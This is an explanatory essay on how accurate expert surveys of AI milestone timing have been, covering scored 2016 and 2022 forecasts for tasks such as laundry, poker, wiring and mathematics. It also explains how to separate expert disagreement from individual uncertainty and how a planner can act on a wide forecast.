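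Levermore's impression was that text and coding had run ahead of the forecasts, while games and robotics had fallen behind. Drawing straight lines between the experts' three dates gives an estimate of how many successes they expected. For seven tasks that involve coding, answering or explaining, they expected about two successes, and AI achieved six. For seven games they expected about three, and AI achieved one, in poker. Their worst miss was the video game Angry Birds, where they gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players by mid-2022. For the three physical tasks they expected 0.8 successes, mostly from laundry, and AI achieved none, so the evidence that robotics was behind schedule is a shortfall of less than one milestone.

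### How much skill the score shows

Levermore also tested whether the experts would have scored better if they had been more or less optimistic overall. With every date 1.5 times further away, the score would have been 0.26, and with every date 1.5 times closer, 0.29. Both are worse than their actual score of 0.21, which he took as a modest reason to trust their other dates.

Some of that advantage comes from the rounding. With straight lines between the dates instead, the experts' original dates score about 0.22, compared with 0.23 for later dates and 0.25 for earlier ones. The original dates still do best, but only slightly better than the later ones.

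The score also looks less impressive because someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks AI had met, would have scored 0.21 too. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, so the experts deserve credit for getting the total about right. Their ranking of the tasks also helped, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random. He shuffled them only once, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, still clearly worse than 0.21.

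The verdicts are partly subjective, and Levermore's own 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. He first published a score of 0.19, then changed his mind about two tasks. His new verdict on beating the best players at the game StarCraft didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The whole change in the score came from the other task, explaining a machine's game moves to a layman.

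High-school history essays were another borderline case. A reader thought ChatGPT could already write one that would get high marks. Levermore had it write about whaling and the industrial revolution and sent the essay to a friend who teaches history. She gave it 5 out of 9. He later wrote that GPT-4 probably met the standard, but he didn't change his verdict because the model wasn't public at his cutoff date.

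He counted only public achievements, so he may have missed things that labs could do but hadn't shown. He also warns that accuracy over six years may not carry over to forecasts for the middle of the century.

### The ten-year check

By the middle of 2026, ten years had passed since the 2016 survey. The table uses the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing and the verdicts from the earlier sections on physical tasks, songs and novels. House wiring is missing because the researchers added it in 2023.

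| Milestone | Chance by mid-2026 | Verdict | Squared gap if met | Squared gap if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 90% | Disputed | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 50% | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Win a 5 km city race | 50% | Met | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 50% | Probably met | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New song in a given artist's style | 50% | Disputed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
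| Fiction good enough for the *New York Times* list | 10% | Disputed | 0.81 | 0.01 |

For the three physical tasks, the experts' score is (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.17 if laundry counts as met. If it doesn't, the score is (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.44, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. For the creative tasks, the score is 0.17 if AI still can't write a bestseller and 0.44 if it can.

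Over all six tasks, only the verdicts on laundry and the bestseller affect the score. The experts score 0.17 if both verdicts favor them, 0.30 if one does and 0.44 if neither does. Laundry folding is more likely than not to be feasible already, so the better physical score is more likely. The bestseller is too hard to judge to say which creative score is more likely.

The Brier score ignores the four 50% forecasts, so it helps to count successes as well. The experts expected 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 3 of the six. Someone who accepts only public demonstrations would count one, the race, since no AI-generated song is known to have reached the US Top 40. Someone who resolves every doubt in AI's favor would count five. The experts' three is in the middle of that range. (With Levermore's extra year for labs, these forecasts wouldn't come due until mid-2027.)

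In the fixed-years framing, where people gave probabilities, the median chances within ten years were 55% for laundry, 27.5% for the Top 40 song and 1% for the bestseller. The table's figures of 90%, 50% and 10% come from people who gave years. If AI can now do the first two tasks but not the third, the people who gave years did much better on these tasks, scoring 0.09 against 0.24 (lower is better). If AI can do none of them, the people who gave probabilities did better, scoring 0.13 against 0.36. Even after ten years, which framing is more accurate depends on what counts as success.

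### Mathematics and wiring

According to Grace and colleagues, the aggregate expert forecast in 2023 was that AI would first be able to wire a house in 2040, prove publishable mathematical theorems in 2045, and solve a long-standing mathematical problem in 2050. Progress since then has been much faster in mathematics than in wiring.

For the 2050 milestone, AI receives a list of famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one "without more input from humans". For the milestone on publishable theorems, it has to come up with the theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously".

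AI's results on mathematical tests have improved quickly. Grace and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 2% when a group of forecasters began predicting it and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Both tests use problems with known answers, so these results alone don't meet either milestone.

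No comparable progress is known in house wiring, where robots do only small parts of the job, such as drilling holes. The experts were therefore probably wrong about which would come first.

The 2016 respondents expected mathematics to take even longer. They gave AI a 10% chance of producing publishable theorems by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

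Each respondent saw four tasks, so only about one in 120 saw both wiring and the unsolved mathematics problem. The order of the two forecasts therefore comes from averages over mostly different people.

AI has probably progressed faster in mathematics because it can practice at the speed of a computer. A proof checker can reject thousands of bad arguments in the time a robot needs to pull one cable through a wall. Respondents may also have judged a task's difficulty by how few people can do it, which would make wiring a house seem much easier than solving a math problem that has been open for decades.

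### How experts revised their dates

Forecast dates have moved both earlier and later between surveys. Zhang and colleagues found that their 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016. But when Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those in the later surveys, 15 had moved later and three earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

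A forecast date can move later even if experts have not become more pessimistic. If they say "ten years" in 2016 and again in 2022, the date moves from 2026 to 2032. This happened with the 5 km race. The expected wait for laundry fell only slightly, from 5.5 years in the first survey to five in the second, while the wait for LEGO fell from ten years to five.

In his Asterisk article on these surveys, Scott Alexander calculates that the predicted date for the median task moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would not have moved if experts had stuck to their original dates, and would have moved six years if they had kept giving the same number of years. He suspects that many people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem. This is similar to Platt's Law, a joke among forecasters that human-level AI is always about 30 years away.

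Respondents in 2022 had good reason to choose a later date for laundry, because the earlier 50% date had passed without a robot that could keep up with a store employee. For the race, the revision made the forecast worse. The 2016 median of 2026 was nearly right, and the 2022 median was six years too late.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but had not yet published the results in October 2025.

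### Forecasts for things AI could already do

Alexander's most damaging criticism is that the 2022 respondents gave future dates for some tasks AI had already done. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat top professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series. In 2022 the median respondent expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents also predicted that AI would write simple Python code and group images of unfamiliar objects in 2025, but by Alexander's grading it had done both in 2021.

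He counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that had arrived later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

Respondents may have given future dates for tasks AI had already done because they assumed that a question on a list of future achievements meant something harder. For instance, the poker program Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, while a tournament player has to manage a stack that grows and shrinks. A careful respondent could have decided that AI had not yet won a poker tournament.

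Alexander tests this excuse with ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five more milestones. Nobody could have seen these as trick questions, because no public system had done the tasks when the survey was open. The median forecasts for the five ranged from four to ten years. Under the survey's definition, the right answer was close to zero years, since a lab was within months of doing the tasks.

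The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would manage the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. He graded the forecasts in June 2023, when AI could not yet do most of the tasks, so the figure could be different now.

AI Impacts is not known to have answered this criticism directly. Grace and colleagues explain that they kept every 2016 task in the later surveys whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. This kept the surveys comparable and made Alexander's test possible.

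In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Katja Grace lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Because the experts disagree so much, she notes, their individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined forecast could still be good. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, since a government deciding whether to regulate a technology is already relying on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

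That is a good argument for running the survey, but the 2022 dates Alexander criticizes are medians, so combining the answers had not removed the error. Respondents may have known their own area of AI well but not followed the others. A specialist in computer vision had no particular reason to know about a poker program from three years earlier.

### Scores for more recent forecasts

Newer scoring exercises cover shorter periods and mostly deal with software. Epoch AI reviewed what 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, had predicted for the end of 2025. The median forecasts for AI test scores were good, while the forecast for company revenue was about half the real figure:

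| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters badly underestimated revenue even though they were unusually optimistic, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI thinks part of the error, but not most of it, came from using a starting figure that was several months old.

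Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI concludes that the group was mostly right about test scores and had mixed results on risks and real-world effects. It suggests that they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

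Neither the revenue figures nor the mathematics scores are evidence about robots, and the survey that Epoch AI reviewed had no physical tasks. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each category it gives an easier task about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year and a harder one about 20%, so around five of the ten tasks should succeed if the forecasts are well calibrated. This design avoids the weakness of the 50% forecasts in the ten-year check, which receive the same score whatever happens. It would also work well for household chores, for example with shirts at 80% and fitted sheets at 20%. No comparable scoring of recent robot forecasts is known, so it is unclear whether forecasters have been as accurate about physical work.

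## What wide disagreement shows about uncertainty

Few forecasts about physical work can be checked yet, so readers often judge the experts by how much they disagree. Disagreement doesn't always mean ignorance, even when one expert says 2030 and another says 2080. A wide aggregate forecast also doesn't always come from disagreement.

### Three kinds of spread

Suppose ten experts forecast when a robot will be able to wire a house. They all think it depends on whether a new type of robot hand works, and each gives even odds to year 5 and year 50. In a second group of ten, five are certain of year 5 and five are certain of year 50. The average forecast is the same for both groups, with a 0% chance before year 5, 50% from then until year 50, and 100% afterwards. Readers who see only the average can't tell which group produced it.

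A formula called the law of total variance separates the two cases. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If $T$ is the date and $I$ is an expert picked at random, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[T\mid I]\bigr)$$

The first term on the right is individual uncertainty, the average of the experts' own variances. The second is disagreement, the variance of their mean dates. In the first group, each expert's mean is 27.5 years and both possible dates are 22.5 years from it, so the variance is 22.5² = 506.25. The table adds a third group, which is partly divided.

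| Ten experts | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% to year 5 and 50% to year 50 | 506.25 | 0 | 506.25 |
| Five are sure of year 5, five of year 50 | 0 | 506.25 | 506.25 |
| Five give 80% to year 5 and 20% to year 50, five the reverse | 324 | 182.25 | 506.25 |

Disagreement among experts is different from statistical error, which is how far the average answer in a survey may be from the average across everyone the researchers could have asked. Suppose half of a profession is certain that AI will match humans in year 5, and the other half is certain it will happen in year 50. If researchers ask ten members at random how likely it is by year 20, the average answer has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If they ask 1,000, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, but the profession is still evenly split.

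The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around the average HLMI curve shows only the uncertainty in that average. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

A wide forecast can reflect uncertainty that experts share or disagreement between confident experts, and each calls for a different response. Surveying more experts reduces only statistical error. If all the experts are unsure whether a robot hand works, someone has to test it. If half are sure that it works and half are sure that it doesn't, one half is wrong, and comparing their reasons might show which.

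### How much of the spread is disagreement

The 2023 answers about retail salespeople, with the middle half between 30% and 90% for 2043, look like pure disagreement. But someone who answers 30% or 70% is also unsure herself. For a yes-or-no question, the formula becomes

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)+\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is one person's probability and $\bar p$ is the average. Four equal groups answering 8%, 40%, 70% and 98% would roughly match the percentiles that Adamczewski reports. Their average is 54% and the total variance is 0.248, of which individual uncertainty contributes 0.136 and disagreement 0.113. On this rough estimate, disagreement accounts for about 45% of the spread.

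Forecasts of full automation are more divided. The table uses the 2023 answers from people who gave years.

| | Median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 and 50 years | 7 to 50 years |
| FAOL | 40 and 100 years | 20 to 200 years |

The middle column shows roughly how unsure a typical respondent was, and the last column shows how much respondents differed from one another. For HLMI, the two ranges are about equally wide. For FAOL, the range between respondents is 180 years, three times the 60-year range for a typical respondent.

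Adamczewski also plotted the probability of FAOL on each respondent's fitted curve in particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave FAOL a very low probability and a minority gave it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of about 50% around that time reflects the views of rather few people. He found no such split for HLMI.

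The clusters are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody was asked about 2080 or 2100, so the probabilities for those years come from curve fitting. The clusters also mix answers to two question formats that produce very different dates, and some people near 0% might have had much higher probabilities if they had received the other format. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

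No comparable calculation is known for laundry, wiring or songs, though one could be done with the anonymized data that Grace and colleagues have put online. The small 2016 sample for laundry allows a rough comparison between one person's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents. Someone who gave the median answers of 2, 5.5 and 10 years would place the middle half of her probability between about 3 and 8 years away. The middle half of respondents put their 50% dates in a similar range, between 3 and about 9 years away.

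Measured by variance, however, disagreement about laundry would far outweigh individual uncertainty, because one of the 14 people said 100 years. Even if the other 13 had all said 5.5 years, that one answer would have produced a standard deviation of 24 years. In a sample this small, the way variance divides between disagreement and individual uncertainty can depend on a single person.

The 2016 answers give no sign that experts are less sure about physical tasks than about creative ones. The median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 8 years apart for laundry, 10 for LEGO and 15 for the 5 km race, compared with 15 for each song task and 40 for the bestseller. These gaps don't measure disagreement among experts, and the list of tasks didn't include wiring.

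LEAP provides the best estimate of how much of the spread in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts, though not for household tasks. On many questions, panelists give a central estimate and the values they consider 25% and 75% likely to be too high. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each panelist's answers, pool the curves and use the law of total variance to separate the two sources. Across all such questions, individual uncertainty explains 49% of the variance in the experts' pooled forecasts and disagreement explains 51%.

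| LEAP question | Year | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2040 | 48% | 52% |

In the answers about work hours, experts differed from one another about as much as a typical expert was unsure of their own estimate. The middle half of experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%. Experts disagree no more about driverless cars, the closest of these topics to physical work, than about AI in offices.

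These percentages are based on the experts' own ranges, without any correction for overconfidence. If the ranges are too narrow, disagreement will look more important than it is. If every expert's range were twice as wide, with the same central estimates, individual uncertainty would explain about 79% of the variation instead of 49%.

### Agreement can hide uncertainty

Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, found that disagreement among forecasters and the forecasters' own uncertainty moved together too little to matter economically, in both calm and volatile periods. They used a European Central Bank survey in which professional forecasters give probabilities as well as best guesses for growth, inflation and unemployment. Many economic surveys collect only best guesses, so researchers may be tempted to use disagreement as a measure of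 uncertainty.

*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* explains that overall uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability forecasters expect from future shocks that affect everyone. For example, a war that cut off the supply of computer chips would delay laundry and wiring robots whatever anyone had predicted. Experts could therefore all give the same date and still be very unsure of it. How well disagreement measures uncertainty depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. It is probably a poor measure for forecasts about a fast-changing technology several decades ahead.

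Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that economists' ordinary forecasts were fairly close together. When the same economists had to assume rapid AI progress, including robots that can help in any home or factory, the range of plausible outcomes grew. The economists had agreed partly because most considered such progress unlikely, not because they knew what effects it would have.

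### "Experts disagree, so nobody knows"

If forecasters are equally reliable, have the same evidence and answer the same question, wide disagreement among them means that most must be far from the truth and that an outsider can't tell who is close. But each of these three premises is open to doubt.

Experts often interpret the same question differently. LEAP excluded a question about AI in school classrooms from its analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, despite extensive checks beforehand. Likewise, two people could agree about every existing robot and still give dates ten years apart because they pictured different kinds of laundry.

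Differences in definitions and question formats explain only part of the spread. Everyone who gave a probability for retail salespeople by 2043 saw the same definition in the same format, and their answers still differed widely. Different readings of "retail salesperson" could account for some of that, but probably not most of it.

Forecasters may disagree partly because they don't have the same evidence. Several LEAP panelists skip questions because they have inside information, so some people clearly know things that others don't. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of those who answered the first wave. Forecasters also differ in how much thought they have given the subject. In the 2023 researcher survey, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Some of the spread may therefore be between considered views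 and quick guesses. If so, a few respondents could know much more than the range suggests.

But people also disagree about evidence they share. One LEAP panelist wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release didn't justify expecting rapid progress in the next five. Another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought it could lead to highly autonomous systems. More information about the past wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they differ over how to extrapolate from it.

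For physical tasks, no forecaster is clearly known to be more reliable than the others, since nobody has a long record of scored forecasts about robots. Superforecasters have a record on other subjects, but they mostly agree with the experts, so following them would change little.

Murphy and colleagues also had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public, and checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different expectations for AI. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. More accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI but slower progress in driverless cars and drug discovery. Selecting the best forecasters would therefore not have produced clearly different forecasts. Past accuracy might matter more among specialists, which LEAP should eventually be able to test because it keeps scoring the same people.

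Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong, because people can disagree about one date and agree about another. Among respondents asked in 2023 for the chance of FAOL within 50 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 0% to 60%. For FAOL within ten years, they ran only from 0% to 10%. Perhaps nobody knows whether machines will be able to do every job by 2073, but nearly all of these respondents thought it unlikely by 2033. They could all be wrong about 2033, but their disagreement about 2073 isn't evidence that they are.

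### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the true date is 2040 and three experts say 2030, 2036 and 2060. They miss by 10, 4 and 20 years, but their average, 2042, misses by only two. For any set of guesses,

$$(\text{error of the average})^2=\text{average squared error}-\text{variance of the guesses}$$

Here the average squared error is 172 and the variance of the guesses is 168. The difference, 4, is the squared error of the average guess, so the average is off by two years. Measured this way, the average can never do worse than a typical member of the group. The formula also shows that guesses can differ widely and still have an accurate average. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields.

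Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, however many people are surveyed. If all three experts had given dates 20 years later, they would have disagreed as much as before, but their average would have been 2062, 22 years too late. Framing effects are a sign that such errors exist. Changing the format of a question moves a large group's average answer by many years, so the average from at least one of the two formats must be far from correct.

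Forecasters can share an error that comes from the question itself. When LEAP asked about work hours assisted by generative AI, it told panelists that the current share was 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the share panelists were given. A panelist who expected the same ninefold growth from 4.1% would have answered about 37%. Because everyone saw the same starting figure, the spread of their answers did not reveal the problem.

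If LEAP's scenarios for 2030 anchored the panelists, their answers could likewise agree closely and still all be too optimistic. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even a fairly optimistic Wall Street analyst expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade.

In other cases, very different groups have agreed on forecasts that were probably too cautious. LEAP's experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and a model had almost reached that level before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute received nearly the same forecast from superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours).

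Averaging probabilities can also be too cautious. Suppose two experts start from even odds that a robot will pass a test. One studies its hands and the other its software, and each arrives at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their average is 80%, but if their evidence is independent, their combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. Murphy and colleagues likewise warn that pooling forecasts isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine them, even when each forecaster is well calibrated. A pooled curve can therefore be wider than the group's combined knowledge justifies.

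### Planning with a wide forecast

An official might have to decide in 2027 whether to pay for another place on a four-year electrician's course. The aggregate forecast from 2023 gives an even chance that AI will be able to wire a house by 2040, but individual experts disagree widely. She might feel she can't decide until they agree.

Some made-up numbers show why she can. Suppose the place costs $40,000, and a qualified electrician produces $10,000 a year more than the same person would in another job. Over a 20-year career that comes to $200,000, a net gain of $160,000. In the worst case, robots take over all the work on the day the trainee qualifies in 2031, and the $40,000 is lost. The place is worth funding unless the chance of this worst case is above 80%, the point at which the expected loss (0.8 × $40,000) equals the expected gain (0.2 × $160,000). An expert who puts that chance at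 5% and one who puts it at 60% should therefore both recommend paying for the place.

The official therefore needs only the forecast chance of a very early takeover. Whether the long tail ends in 2080 or 2300 makes no difference to her. Even if the robots became feasible early, the worst case wouldn't necessarily follow, since companies would still have to build them, get them approved and sell them.

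Deciding whether to open a new training college that needs 30 years to pay for itself is harder. An expert who expects robots to take over the work in 2035 would advise against it, while one who expects this in 2080 would support it. The official so has good reason to pay for flexibility, for example by renting space or designing workshops that could later serve other trades.

She can also decide in advance what would change her mind. Epoch AI finds that robots that move around by themselves are already in commercial use, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects are still mostly confined to the lab. She would therefore learn little from a robot that drives itself around a building site, but a lot from one that pulls and connects cable in an unfamiliar house.

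Disagreement makes such a test more useful. Suppose half of the experts expect robot electricians to arrive early and see an 80% chance of a successful cable demonstration by 2030, while the other half expect them to arrive late and see a 10% chance. If the official starts out trusting both camps equally, a demonstration by 2030 should raise her confidence in the early camp to 89%, and the lack of one should lower it to 18%. If every expert had given the same 45% chance, she would still learn something about robots from the result, but it wouldn't help her decide which experts to believe.

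Someone deciding how many electricians to train would need to know more than the exact date when robots will be able to wire houses. Cheaper wiring might lead people to build and renovate more, and older houses could need human electricians for decades after robots can wire new ones. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to it, not on how fast AI will improve. Yet economists who differ on those effects can favor the same policy. In the same survey, 72% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, while only 14% supported a job guarantee.
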